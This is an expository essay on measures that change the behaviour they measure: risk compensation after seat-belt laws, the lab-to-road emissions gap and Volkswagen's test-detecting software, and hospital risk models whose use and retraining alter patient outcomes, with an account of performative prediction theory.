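Peltzman compared the actual death rate with an estimate of what it would have been without the standards, based on past trends in deaths and on economic and other variables. In an interview, Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalls that his research assistant could find no benefit. The data suggested that the standards had saved some people inside cars, but that more pedestrians had died and there had been more non-fatal accidents. He was surest that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate", as quoted in the Fraser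 Institute's *Regulation* (2023).

That is an offset of about 100%. If the engineers were right about the devices and the extra crashes were as deadly as the rest, people must have changed their driving so much that crashes became about a fifth more common, enough to cancel the benefit.

Critics soon attacked Peltzman's statistics. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed the equations he had used to predict what would have happened without regulation, on which his result depended, and found them unstable. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that he had lumped together deaths that needed separate treatment. A boom in motorcycling, for example, would raise deaths outside cars even if car drivers' behavior did not change. Using the same kind of model, but allowing for motorcycles and removing some of Peltzman's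 indirect measures, Robertson found that regulation had reduced deaths.

Other researchers came to similar conclusions. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offset, but much too little to cancel the engineering benefit. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or none. *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (Robertson, 1981) used data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes to estimate that the standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths from 1975 to 1978. Regulated cars also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, the opposite of what Peltzman had found, but better brakes could explain part of that and hide some careless driving.

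Peltzman now calls his own study "primitive" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He still defends the theory and says the remaining dispute is about how large the response is in particular cases.

### What happened when states required belts

New York passed the first American law requiring people to wear seat belts in December 1984, and by 1997 every other state except New Hampshire had followed. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, combined the dates of these laws with each state's traffic deaths and belt use from 1983 to 1997. Most of the figures on belt use came from counts by observers at intersections.

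States with higher belt use had more deaths per mile, both inside and outside vehicles. This seems to suggest an even stronger effect than Peltzman claimed, but danger could explain both the belt use and the deaths, because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous. Cohen and Einav think that some earlier studies mistook this pattern for risk compensation.

Cohen and Einav dealt with this problem in two steps. First they compared each state with itself over time, allowing for changes common to the whole country. Then they used only the part of the change in belt use that the laws could explain. This second step works if the timing of the laws was unrelated to how dangerous the roads were. They argue that the timing depended mostly on crowded legislative agendas, and they found no sign that deaths had been rising before the laws.

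Primary laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, raised belt use by about 22 percentage points. Secondary laws, which let police fine unbelted drivers only after stopping them for something else, raised it by about 11. Each extra percentage point of belt use saved about 136 occupants' lives a year. Cohen and Einav found no statistically significant effect on deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

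Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019, by which time another 21 states had moved from secondary to primary laws. They used newer methods that allow the effect of a law to differ between states and to grow over time. Primary laws reduced occupant deaths by 5% to 9%. The effect of secondary laws was smaller and depended on the method. In most versions of the analysis, neither kind of law had a detectable effect on people outside vehicles.

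The evidence against risk compensation is good but not uniform. In one of Cohen and Einav's calculations, primary laws were associated with about 9% more deaths outside vehicles, an increase they could not explain. That result was no longer statistically significant when Anderson and colleagues added the later years. But when they gave populous states more weight, moving from a secondary to a primary law was associated with more deaths outside vehicles in three of four versions.

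### How large an offset the figures allow

At first sight, the occupant figures imply a substantial offset. Laboratory evidence suggests that belts prevent 40% to 50% of deaths among front-seat passengers in a crash. If a primary law raises belt use from 30% to 52%, and belts prevent 45% of deaths, occupant deaths should fall by about 11%. A fall of 5% to 9% would then mean that drivers offset roughly 20% to 55% of the expected reduction. The American road safety agency's forecast also seems to imply an offset. The agency expected a rise in belt use from 68% to 90% to save 5,536 lives a year, while Cohen and Einav's estimates imply 1,500 to 3,000.

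Cohen and Einav attribute this second gap to measurement. The agency based its estimate on belt use among drivers in fatal crashes, then applied it to roadside counts of belt use.

Careful drivers may also buckle up first. Suppose a law persuades 20 drivers in every 100 to wear belts, and belts halve the risk of death. If the 20 are typical drivers, deaths fall by 10%. If they are careful drivers with half the average risk, deaths fall by 5%. That looks like an offset of 50%, although nobody has changed how they drive. Cohen and Einav's use of the laws' dates does not remove this problem, but they did test for it. If the most reckless drivers are the last to comply, extra belt use should save more lives where most people already wear belts. They found no sign of this.

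Deaths outside vehicles are the better test, because riskier driving would increase them and neither of the other explanations predicts an increase. But the test is imprecise. In one version of Cohen and Einav's estimates, a 10% rise in belt use (from 50% to 55%, say) is consistent with anything from about 3% fewer deaths outside vehicles to 2% more. Even a 2% increase would offset only about a fifth of the lives saved inside vehicles, because roughly seven people die inside a vehicle for every one who dies outside.

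But if drivers were causing 2% more crashes, some of the extra crashes would kill occupants too, so belts would have saved more people if drivers hadn't changed their behavior. When these deaths are counted, the offset could be as high as two thirds. The data therefore rule out full cancellation much more firmly than a partial offset. The best estimates of the effect on deaths outside vehicles fall on either side of zero, depending on the version.

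### Watching drivers

Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a chapter from a book on traffic safety, reviews research on how belt use affects driving itself. On a test track, drivers did not systematically change their speed when they put on a belt or took one off. In field studies, drivers whom a law had compelled to wear belts behaved much like people who did not wear them. The track result is weak evidence on its own because a test track has no pedestrians or time pressure, but it is consistent with the data on deaths.

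The chapter puts the offset for belt laws between −20% and 10%, a range based on its author's judgement of the evidence rather than a calculation. The offset could be negative because fastening a belt may remind a driver that crashes happen.

Drivers respond much more to some other changes. In one experiment, people sat in a stationary car and decided when it was too late to cross in front of an oncoming one. The experimenter set their car's acceleration to strong or weak and let them practise with each. Strong acceleration gave them an extra half second of safety margin. They used 0.37 seconds of it by accepting shorter gaps, an offset of 74%.

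One researcher predicted that anti-lock brakes would cut severe crashes in Germany by 10% to 15%. A separate study in Munich randomly assigned drivers to taxis with or without the brakes. Taxis with the brakes were in fewer crashes of some types and more of others, but the total did not change. Their drivers seemed to have become less careful on snow and ice. The extra crashes were milder than the ones the brakes prevented, so the brakes probably still reduced harm, though by less than predicted.

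### When people offset protection

Drivers have to notice a change before they can respond to it. The chapter's author knew of no case in which drivers had responded measurably to an invisible safety improvement, such as a steel beam inside a car door. Drivers can respond to better brakes because they feel them every time the car slows down.

But drivers notice seat belts too, so their response must also depend on what they gain by taking more risk. With better brakes or tyres, a driver can go faster and still feel in control. A belt doesn't change how the car handles and is useful only in a crash, which most drivers hardly expect. According to Science Serving Society, the chance of something unpleasant happening influences people much more than how bad it would be. For example, the prospect of a $20 fine does more to slow traffic than the danger of being killed while speeding.

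This is a problem for Peltzman's model, in which halving the harm from a crash has the same effect on the driver as halving the chance of one. The model may suit racing drivers better, since they can gain a lot by going slightly faster. Most commuters would gain much less, and few are likely to weigh a minute saved against a tiny change in their chance of death.

To offset a safety measure, people must also control the risk. Drivers choose their speed and following distance, so they can easily use better brakes to drive faster. A passenger who puts on a belt controls neither, and a driver can't make an intersection as safe as an open stretch of road.

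These conditions help explain why the offset is larger for brakes than for belts, but people can also misjudge how well protected they are. One study compared 400 painted pedestrian crossings with 400 unpainted ones over five years. Drivers hit 177 people on the painted crossings and 31 on the others. More people used the painted crossings, but the risk per person was still about twice as high, probably because the paint made pedestrians feel safer without making drivers more careful. Taken at face value, the offset is well above 100%, although people who choose a painted crossing may differ from those who don't.

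### Wilde's claim that people hold risk constant

The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further than Peltzman. His theory of *risk homeostasis* holds that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until they return to it. Any safety measure that did not change the target would then be fully offset. The commuter with the new belt would keep speeding up until her chance of a crash had doubled to 8 in 1,000, whether or not the time saved was worth it to her.

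People sometimes respond strongly to danger. When Sweden and Iceland switched from driving on the left to driving on the right, many expected more deaths, but deaths fell substantially. Drivers who offset only part of a change in risk still show risk compensation, but Wilde's theory requires them to offset all of it every time. Belt laws have reduced deaths, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed target level of risk. Americans were about ten times as likely to die per mile travelled in 1921 as in 1988, and the chapter's author calculated that no reasonable correction for time spent on the road could remove the difference.

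Defenders of risk homeostasis can reply that people hold constant the risk they *feel*, which may differ from the actual risk. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study of behaviour during the Covid-19 pandemic, treats risk compensation as a claim about what people do and risk homeostasis as one possible psychological explanation of it. The study found compensation that was, in the words of its full title, "at best partial".

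Researchers have no agreed way to measure how much risk drivers feel. This makes a theory about felt risk harder to refute, and it also means that a government cannot use the theory to predict how many lives a seat-belt law will save.

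## Car emissions tests and the gap between laboratory and road

Carmakers study the official emissions test far more closely than most drivers study a seat-belt law. Their engineers know the test second by second, and the result affects taxes, sales and possible fines. For about two decades, European authorities measured the fuel use of new cars with almost the same procedure, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). Over that time, cars improved far more in the test than on the road.

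### How the NEDC worked

The car stood in a laboratory with its driving wheels on rollers. A test driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds for just under 20 minutes, driving a slow urban section four times and then a faster one that briefly reached 120 km/h. The laboratory measured the carbon dioxide (CO2) in the exhaust and calculated fuel use from it, since nearly all the carbon in fuel ends up as CO2. The rollers had to resist the wheels about as much as air and road would. To find the right setting, the carmaker let the car coast on a track and timed how quickly it lost speed.

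A fixed procedure lets laboratories in different countries compare cars fairly, but it also lets engineers see exactly what to improve. In the NEDC the car stood still for roughly a quarter of the time, so a system that switches off the engine when the car stops saved much more fuel in the test than it would for a motorway commuter. The car also accelerated gently, and the air conditioning was off.

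The rules left carmakers other legal choices. They could time the coasting car on a very smooth track, with hard tyres that rolled easily. They could start the laboratory test with a full battery, so that the engine used less fuel to charge it, and keep the room near the top of the permitted 20 to 30°C range. They could then declare a CO2 value up to 4% below the laboratory measurement.

### How the gap grew

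The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has tracked how much more CO2 cars emit on the road than in the test, as a percentage of the official value. The 2018 edition, *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019), combined data on about 1.3 million cars in eight countries, including drivers' fuel logs, company fuel cards and magazine tests. GFEI, an international fuel-economy initiative, and Wheels Within Wales' *Mileage gap widens between test and true figures* give results from the earlier 2014 and 2016 editions.

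| Year of car | Gap under the NEDC | Road data |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 8% | Several countries |
| 2010 | 21% | German drivers' fuel logs |
| 2011 | 24% | German drivers' fuel logs |
| 2014 | 38% | Several countries |
| 2016 | 42% (about 39% in the next edition) | Several countries |
| 2017 | 39% | Several countries |

Drivers who log their fuel use are volunteers and may not be typical. But that would distort the size of the gap more than its trend, and the gap grew in every sample.

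The average official value fell 30%, from 170 grams per kilometre in 2001 to 119 in 2017. Adding each year's gap gives road emissions of about 184 grams in 2001 and 165 in 2017, a drop of only 10%. About two thirds of the official improvement therefore appeared only in laboratory tests. Tietge and colleagues estimate that the gap costs the average driver about €400 a year in unexpected fuel bills.

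### Why it grew

The gap was already 8% in 2001, eight years before the EU set binding CO2 standards. *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe* lists side winds, rain and hills among the factors that raise fuel use on real roads but that laboratory tests neglect. These factors help explain the early gap, but they cannot explain why it grew to five times that size, because Europe's weather and terrain did not change that much.

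The 2014 edition of the ICCT series followed individual models and found that the gap rose sharply when a carmaker redesigned one, which points to changes in the cars themselves. Drift, such as worse traffic or more use of air conditioning, could explain some of the growth, but it would widen the gap gradually, and for old and new models alike.

The timing also suggests a response to the rules. Official emissions fell by about 1% a year until 2007 and by 3% a year from 2008, and carmakers met their 2015 target two years early. The gap stopped growing after 2015. The ICCT suggested three possible reasons in a press release: the next targets would not apply until 2020, outsiders were watching road performance more closely, and carmakers were selling fewer diesels, which tend to have larger gaps.

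A redesign can widen the gap, though, if the carmaker prepares the new model more cleverly for the test or adds equipment that saves fuel mainly in the kind of driving the test includes. *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe* says that margins in the certification procedure contribute "between 10 and 20%" to a gap of around 40%. If that means percentage points, permitted margins made up a quarter to a half of the gap. Either way, most of the CO2 gap can be explained without fraud.

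### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

Volkswagen's fraud mainly concerned nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University working for the ICCT fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. They published the results in May 2014. Two of the cars were Volkswagens that had passed in the laboratory. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

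Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars in December 2014, but California's regulator tested them again and found little improvement. By September 2015, American regulators were refusing to approve the company's next diesel models, and that month it admitted that it had installed software to detect the test. The software used signals such as speed, air pressure, how long the engine had been running and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. It ran the exhaust cleaning fully during a test and cut it back on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software. Clean Energy Wire (2024) credits ICCT analysis with bringing the scandal to light.

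A car can emit more on the road than in the laboratory even if the carmaker did not cheat, because real driving is harder on an engine than the test. A better check for cheating is to repeat the test's pattern of speeds while changing something that should hardly affect emissions, such as running it outdoors on a track or starting with a warm engine. If emissions then multiply, the car probably detects the official test and lowers its emissions for it. The software code or an admission can settle the question. This check does not reveal the use of hard tyres or a full battery, which lower the official figure without the car detecting anything. To find their effect, a laboratory has to test an ordinary car under ordinary settings and compare the result with the declared value.

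The legal line was less clear than the Volkswagen case suggests. Many European diesels reduced their exhaust cleaning in cool weather. Carmakers said this protected the engine, a justification EU law accepts in some circumstances. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software giving full cleaning only between 15 and 33°C was a defeat device, the legal term for equipment that weakens emission controls in normal use. It also ruled that such software could be lawful only under a narrow exception.

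### A new laboratory test

From September 2017 the EU replaced the NEDC with the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), first for new models and a year later for nearly all new cars. A United Nations body had adopted the procedure in March 2014, before the Volkswagen scandal, although Clean Energy Wire describes the change as following the scandal. The WLTP is still a fixed laboratory test, but it lasts 30 minutes instead of 20, reaches 131 km/h, includes less time standing still and gives carmakers less freedom over tyres, weight and battery charge.

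For cars sold in 2018, the new test (WLTP) gave values about 21% higher than the old one (NEDC), according to the ICCT. Using German drivers' fuel logs, ICCT (2024) found that the gap between laboratory and road for that year's cars was 7.7% under the new test and 32.7% under the old one. By 2022 the gap under the new test had grown to 14.1%. From 2018 to 2022, official emissions of combustion cars fell by 7.3% but road emissions fell by only 2.3%, according to Air Quality News.

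The gap may have grown less than it appears. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*, reanalysed the German logs with different rules for converting fuel to CO2 and removing outliers. They found a gap of 11% to 12% for 2021 to 2023, and no further rise in 2024. The initial gap may also have been artificially small. The EU planned to set its 2025 and 2030 targets as percentage cuts from 2021 WLTP values, so high values in 2021 would make a carmaker's later targets easier to meet. In 2018 the European Commission reported signs that some carmakers were declaring values above their own measurements. If so, part of the later growth in the gap came from carmakers no longer inflating their declared values.

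### On-road tests and fuel meters

The EU also began testing new models on public roads in September 2017, with portable instruments like those used to expose Volkswagen. The route and traffic vary within set bounds, so software has no fixed pattern to detect. The road tests have limits for nitrogen oxides and fine particles but not for CO2, so they do little to close the gap between official and actual fuel use. For CO2, a 2019 regulation requires national authorities to check official values on cars already in use, as the European Commission explains. This makes it harder for manufacturers to get a low official figure by testing a specially prepared car.

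The larger change was to measure ordinary driving. Since 2021, every new car with a combustion engine must have a meter that records its lifetime fuel use and distance driven. Garages read the meter during servicing, if the owner agrees, and since 2023 inspectors have also read it at periodic inspections. Carmakers and national authorities send the readings to the Commission each year. The latest dataset from the European Environment Agency (EEA) covers 9.9 million cars and vans. Because the meter records all driving, a carmaker cannot prepare a car for a single day of testing, though it still supplies the meter and many of the readings.

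CarExpert's *The green tech that's more than three times dirtier* reports that most carmakers at first supplied data for under 5% of their 2021 cars. Later readings raised coverage of that year's cars to about 42%, but the data that Díaz and colleagues used covered only 13% of 2023 cars. In those data, the gap excluding plug-in hybrids was 18% for 2021 cars and 19% for 2023 cars. That is 5 to 7 percentage points higher than in the German logs, probably because the logs come mostly from private drivers, while companies register around 60% of new cars in Europe. The average gap varied by make, from 9% for Toyota to 26% for Renault and Fiat.

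In 2017 the ICCT expected the new test to roughly halve the gap, according to CleanTechnica (2017). The gap fell from 39%, in the last NEDC figures that included company cars, to 19%, which is very close to what the ICCT expected.

### Plug-in hybrids

A plug-in hybrid can run on a battery charged from the mains or on an engine. Its official emissions value depends on the assumed share of its distance driven in battery mode, which regulators call the utility factor. The campaign group T&E found that this assumed share averaged 84% for cars registered from 2021 to 2023, while the meters showed 27%.

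Suppose a plug-in hybrid emits 169 grams per kilometre when running on its engine, the same as the average conventional car on the road. If it covers 84% of its distance in battery mode and emits nothing there, it averages 27 grams. But T&E found that these cars emit 68 grams per kilometre even in battery mode, because the engine starts whenever the electric motor lacks power. If the same car emits that much in battery mode and covers 27% of its distance that way, it averages 142 grams. The official average for 2023 was 28 grams, close to the first result, and the average on the road was 138, close to the second.

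Díaz and colleagues put the gap for plug-in hybrids at 265% for 2021 cars and 401% for 2023 cars. According to T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, the official average for cars registered in 2024 fell to 24 grams while the road average rose to 145, only 14% below conventional cars. One likely reason is that the assumed share of battery driving rises with a car's electric range, so a bigger battery lowers the official figure even if the owner never plugs the car in.

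From the start, regulators assumed that plug-in hybrids would run on battery power more than they do. Carmakers could therefore benefit just by selling more of them, without tuning anything for the test. The EU lowered the assumed share of battery driving for 2025 and plans to lower it again in 2027. Ariadne (2025), a German research project, considers the 2025 assumption still too generous and the 2027 one about right.

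The 2027 correction may not go ahead. In March 2026, car and supplier associations asked the Commission's president to freeze the utility factor (*Freezing of the PHEV Utility Factor under EURO 7 and EURO 6*, 2026). On 4 November the European Parliament's environment committee backed a freeze until the end of 2029, with conditions (*Industrie automobile : le Parlement européen assouplit les objectifs de CO2 pour 2035*, 2026). The committee also voted to lower the CO2 cut required by 2035 from 100% to 87.5%, which would leave room for plug-in hybrids after that date. The full Parliament is expected to vote in December, before it negotiates with governments (The Brussels Times, *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure*).

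Another planned change would use the meters to remove carmakers' incentive to widen the gap. If a carmaker's gap grew, the EU would tighten that carmaker's CO2 target to make up for the excess. The Commission has to publish a method by the end of 2026 for use from 2030, though Díaz and colleagues argue that the correction could start in 2027. It would stop the gap from growing but would not close the existing gap.

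### What the standards achieved

Díaz and colleagues estimate that between 2009 and 2020, average official emissions of new cars fell by 26%, while their emissions on the road fell by 12%. If regulators expected road emissions to fall by the same percentage as official emissions, the offset (the share of the expected reduction that did not occur) was 1 − 12/26, or 54%.

Some of that 12% would have happened without the standards. It is a little over 1% a year, and official emissions were already falling by about 1% a year before the standards. But the gap was growing then too, so emissions on the road must have been falling more slowly than that. The standards therefore probably sped up progress, but by much less than the official figures imply. Their effect was larger if cars would otherwise have become even heavier and more powerful.

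From 2018 to 2023, official emissions fell by 28% and road emissions by 15%. Nearly all of the reduction on the road came from battery electric cars, which emit no tailpipe CO2 in the laboratory or on the road. Excluding these cars, official emissions still fell by 16%, partly because of plug-in hybrids, but road emissions fell by only 1%, so 94% of the official reduction did not occur on the road.

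Electric cars have continued to lower average CO2 emissions. New cars in 2025 averaged 96.7 grams per kilometre in the official test, according to provisional EEA data. This was 10 grams less than in 2024, mainly because the share of battery cars rose from 14.4% to 18.9%. The standards give carmakers a strong reason to sell these cars, but subsidies and cheaper batteries have also raised sales, so only part of the fall is due to the standards.

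## Hospital risk models that change the outcomes they predict

When a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will die, doctors act on the predictions, and what they do affects who dies. The hospital then uses the records of those deaths to judge the model, and often to retrain it. The patients usually don't know about the model or try to influence it, unlike the carmakers, who changed their cars to get a good result in the emissions test.

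### Why asthma seemed to protect people from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die. The plan was to admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One program produced readable rules, including the strange one that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*).

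Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than average, because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and usually put these patients straight into intensive care. The patients probably also sought help sooner, since people with asthma pay more attention to their breathing, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*.

A hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthma patients home without the care that had made them look low-risk, and more of them would have died. Like θ in Lucas's formula, the rule held only under the policy that had produced the data.

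The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each fact about a patient a weight. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1.

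The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with real patients. It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could see the weight for asthma and change it. They had no way to see what else the neural networks had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might have looked low-risk because doctors had treated them intensively.

Caruana and colleagues later reanalyzed one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. They used a newer kind of model that graphs the effect of each factor and lets an expert edit the graph. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more intensive care.

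An expert who sees the asthma graph can delete it or redraw it. But the records contain little evidence of how asthma patients would have fared at home, so the new value is partly a guess. Experts are also most likely to notice patterns that contradict what they know. If hospitals had long given some group of patients poor care, a model that predicted poor survival for that group would look sensible to them.

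### A flag that takes treatment away

A hypothetical hospital gives intensive treatment to all 200 of its patients with some illness. A model flags 100 of them as likely to do badly. With the treatment, 60 of the flagged patients survive, but only 30 would survive without it. Of the other 100 patients, 90 survive either way. The hospital is short of beds, so it stops treating the flagged patients, who seem the least likely to benefit, and 70 of them die instead of 40.

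The hospital stopped giving the treatment to the flagged patients, the only ones it helped. Most of them died and few of the other patients did. As a result, the model's AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.81, and the follow-up data seem to confirm its predictions.

Now suppose the hospital had treated nobody before and uses the same flag to decide whom to treat. Deaths among the flagged patients fall from 70 to 40, and the AUC falls from 0.81 to 0.70. A hospital that judged the flag by its AUC would stop using it here, even though it prevented 30 deaths, and would keep it in the earlier example, where it led to 30 more deaths.

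Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when this happens. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than before. Their proof rests on these conditions:

- One feature, such as fast or slow tumour growth, divides patients into two groups.
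- Before the model, doctors treated either everyone or no one.
- Doctors now treat only the group whose predicted outcome is above some threshold.
- The two groups make up the same shares of patients as before.

Under these conditions, only one group's treatment changes. The AUC then goes up if the outcomes of the two groups move further apart, and down if they move closer together. For a treatment that helps both groups, there are four possibilities:

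| Treated before | Treated now | AUC | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Only patients with a good predicted outcome | Rises | Harmful |
| No one | Only patients with a good predicted outcome | Rises | Beneficial |
| Everyone | Only high-risk patients | Falls | Harmful |
| No one | Only high-risk patients | Falls | Beneficial |

We therefore cannot tell from a change in the AUC whether the model helps patients unless we also know whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now. The conditions do not include the model's accuracy on old data. Even a model that did very well on patients from other hospitals can do harm when doctors start to use it.

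Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to patients in the last stage of cancer. To spare people the side effects, the centre restricts the treatment to those whom a model predicts will live longest, who are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws it from the patients it helps most. Doctors do use some real scores this way. For example, the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. Whether that does harm depends on how much the treatment would have helped those patients, which a survival score does not measure.

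Simulations produced harmful self-fulfilling models even without extreme treatment effects, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. But the simulations use the same two groups and all-or-nothing treatment as the proof. In most hospitals, doctors already treat some patients and not others, and van Amsterdam and colleagues leave that case to later work.

Hospitals can also check whether a model is calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks match actual death rates. In the invented hospital, the model gave flagged patients a 40% chance of dying under the old policy, and 70% died under the new one. That mismatch would show that something had changed, but a mismatch can also mean that the new policy is saving lives, as it could if the model predicted 70% and only 40% died.

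Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, its use has not changed outcomes. Either doctors did not change their treatment decisions, or they changed them only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. A hospital that takes continued calibration as a sign of success may therefore be using a model that does not affect outcomes.

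### What hospital studies show

The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals have used, did badly when outsiders tested it at a large academic centre. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, its AUC was 0.63, it missed two thirds of patients with sepsis, and it raised alerts on 18% of all hospital stays. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that a low AUC like this could partly reflect success, if doctors had acted on the alerts and prevented the worst outcomes.

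A rough calculation suggests that this cannot explain very much. If the model originally flagged 60% of the patients who were heading for sepsis, doctors would have had to prevent sepsis in two of every three patients it correctly flagged for that share to fall to a third. An alert is unlikely to have that large an effect, so the model was probably poor at predicting sepsis.

Another hospital put a model that predicts deaths after surgery into its electronic records. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports a modest but statistically significant fall in the AUC compared with the original model. The fall is not good evidence of feedback either, because the new patients differed from those in the original data and clinicians used the predictions in only some cases.

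The size of the effect is easier to study in simulations, where the model's true accuracy is known. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulates doctors responding to alerts from a published model based on health records. In the simulation, some flagged patients received a treatment they had not received in reality, and it prevented the bad outcome for some of them. The model's measured AUC fell further the more often doctors acted and the better the treatment worked, although its ability to predict had not changed.

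In another simulation, raising the treatment rate by 16 percentage points made the model's measured sensitivity (the share of patients heading for a bad outcome whom it flags) about 40% too low. The share of alerts that appeared correct was about 65% too low. Feedback could therefore easily be large enough to mislead a hospital, but none of these studies measures how large it has been in a hospital that uses a model.

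### Retraining on the model's own results

A hospital that notices its model's predictions are inaccurate will usually retrain the model on newer records. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, show how this can go wrong with an invented example about ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Doctors offer it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives a patient with severe lung failure and an earlier stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so he does not get ECMO, and he dies. Other transplant patients also go without ECMO and die. After the hospital retrains the model on their records, the model predicts a 0% survival rate for such patients.

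ECMO machines may since have improved enough to save such patients, but the hospital won't find out because it no longer tries the treatment on them.

A prediction can also prevent the outcome it predicts. Suppose a model predicts that a patient's blood pressure is about to collapse, doctors give fluids and steroids, and the collapse doesn't happen. In the records, this looks like a false alarm. If the hospital retrains the model on enough of these cases, it will predict a lower risk for similar patients, and doctors may stop treating them in time.

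*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a survey of 84 works on predictions that change outcomes, makes a similar contrast between two kinds of hospital model. Doctors can respond to a high predicted chance of death by withdrawing life-saving care, which makes the prediction come true. A high predicted chance of readmission can instead lead to extra follow-up care that keeps the patient from being readmitted, which is why hospitals buy readmission models.

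The survey also separates changes that a model causes in the data from drift, such as an ageing population. Retraining is a sensible response to drift, but not to deaths that the model helped to cause, because the new model is fitted to those deaths as if they reflected the patients' own risk.

### The theory of performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) developed a mathematical theory of this feedback in *Performative Prediction*. They write θ for a model's settings, the numbers that turn facts about a patient into a prediction. Ordinary machine learning means finding the settings with the smallest average error on data from a fixed distribution D. They replace D with D(θ), the distribution of patients and outcomes that results once people act on the model with those settings.

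If ℓ(z; θ) is the loss, or penalty for error, of model θ on a case z, the *performative risk* is

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ).

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, and a performatively stable model has the lowest average loss of any model on its own D(θ). Retraining means finding the settings that best fit the records produced under the current model. A stable model is a fixed point of retraining because it gives the same model back.

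One of their examples can be adapted to a hospital with two equally large groups of patients. Without a model, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second have complications. The model predicts a complication rate of 50% + θ for the first group and 50% − θ for the second. Doctors put slightly less effort into patients they expect to do badly and more into the others, so a group's actual rate rises by 0.3 points for each point its prediction is above 50% and falls by 0.3 points for each point below.

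The hospital's first model, trained on the old records, predicts a 60% complication rate for the first group. Once doctors act on that prediction, 63% of the group have complications. Retraining raises the prediction to 63% and the actual rate to 63.9%. With further retraining, the two converge at about 64.3%, the stable point. Each round makes the prediction more accurate and leaves the first group slightly worse off.

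The optimal model predicts that 75% of the first group will have complications, and 67.5% then do. This prediction is 7.5 percentage points too high, yet the model's average squared error is 0.225, compared with 0.230 for the stable model. The exaggerated prediction pushes outcomes closer to certainty, which makes them easier to predict. The model is optimal only for the loss that the hospital has chosen. If that loss measures prediction error, the optimal model can be worse for patients than the stable one, as it is for the first group.

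### When retraining settles down

Retraining settled down in this example because doctors reacted only mildly to the predictions. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it always converges to a single stable model if

εβ/γ < 1.

The three letters measure different things:

- Sensitivity, ε, is how far the data can move when the model's settings change by one unit.
- Smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change. The slope determines which way, and how strongly, training pushes the settings.
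- Strong convexity, γ, is how steeply the loss curves upwards on either side of its lowest point. In a steep bowl, a small push moves the lowest point very little.

Changing the model's settings by one unit moves the data by at most ε. That changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ, which moves the best settings by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining changes the model less than the round before. In the hospital with two groups, εβ/γ is 0.3, so each round shrinks the remaining gap to 30% of its size.

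When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose a hospital gives everyone a fully effective preventive drug whenever the predicted risk is above 50%, and gives it to no one otherwise. If the model predicts a high risk, nobody falls ill, so the retrained model predicts no risk. The hospital then stops giving the drug, and everyone falls ill. The next retrained model predicts a high risk again, and the cycle repeats because no stable model exists.

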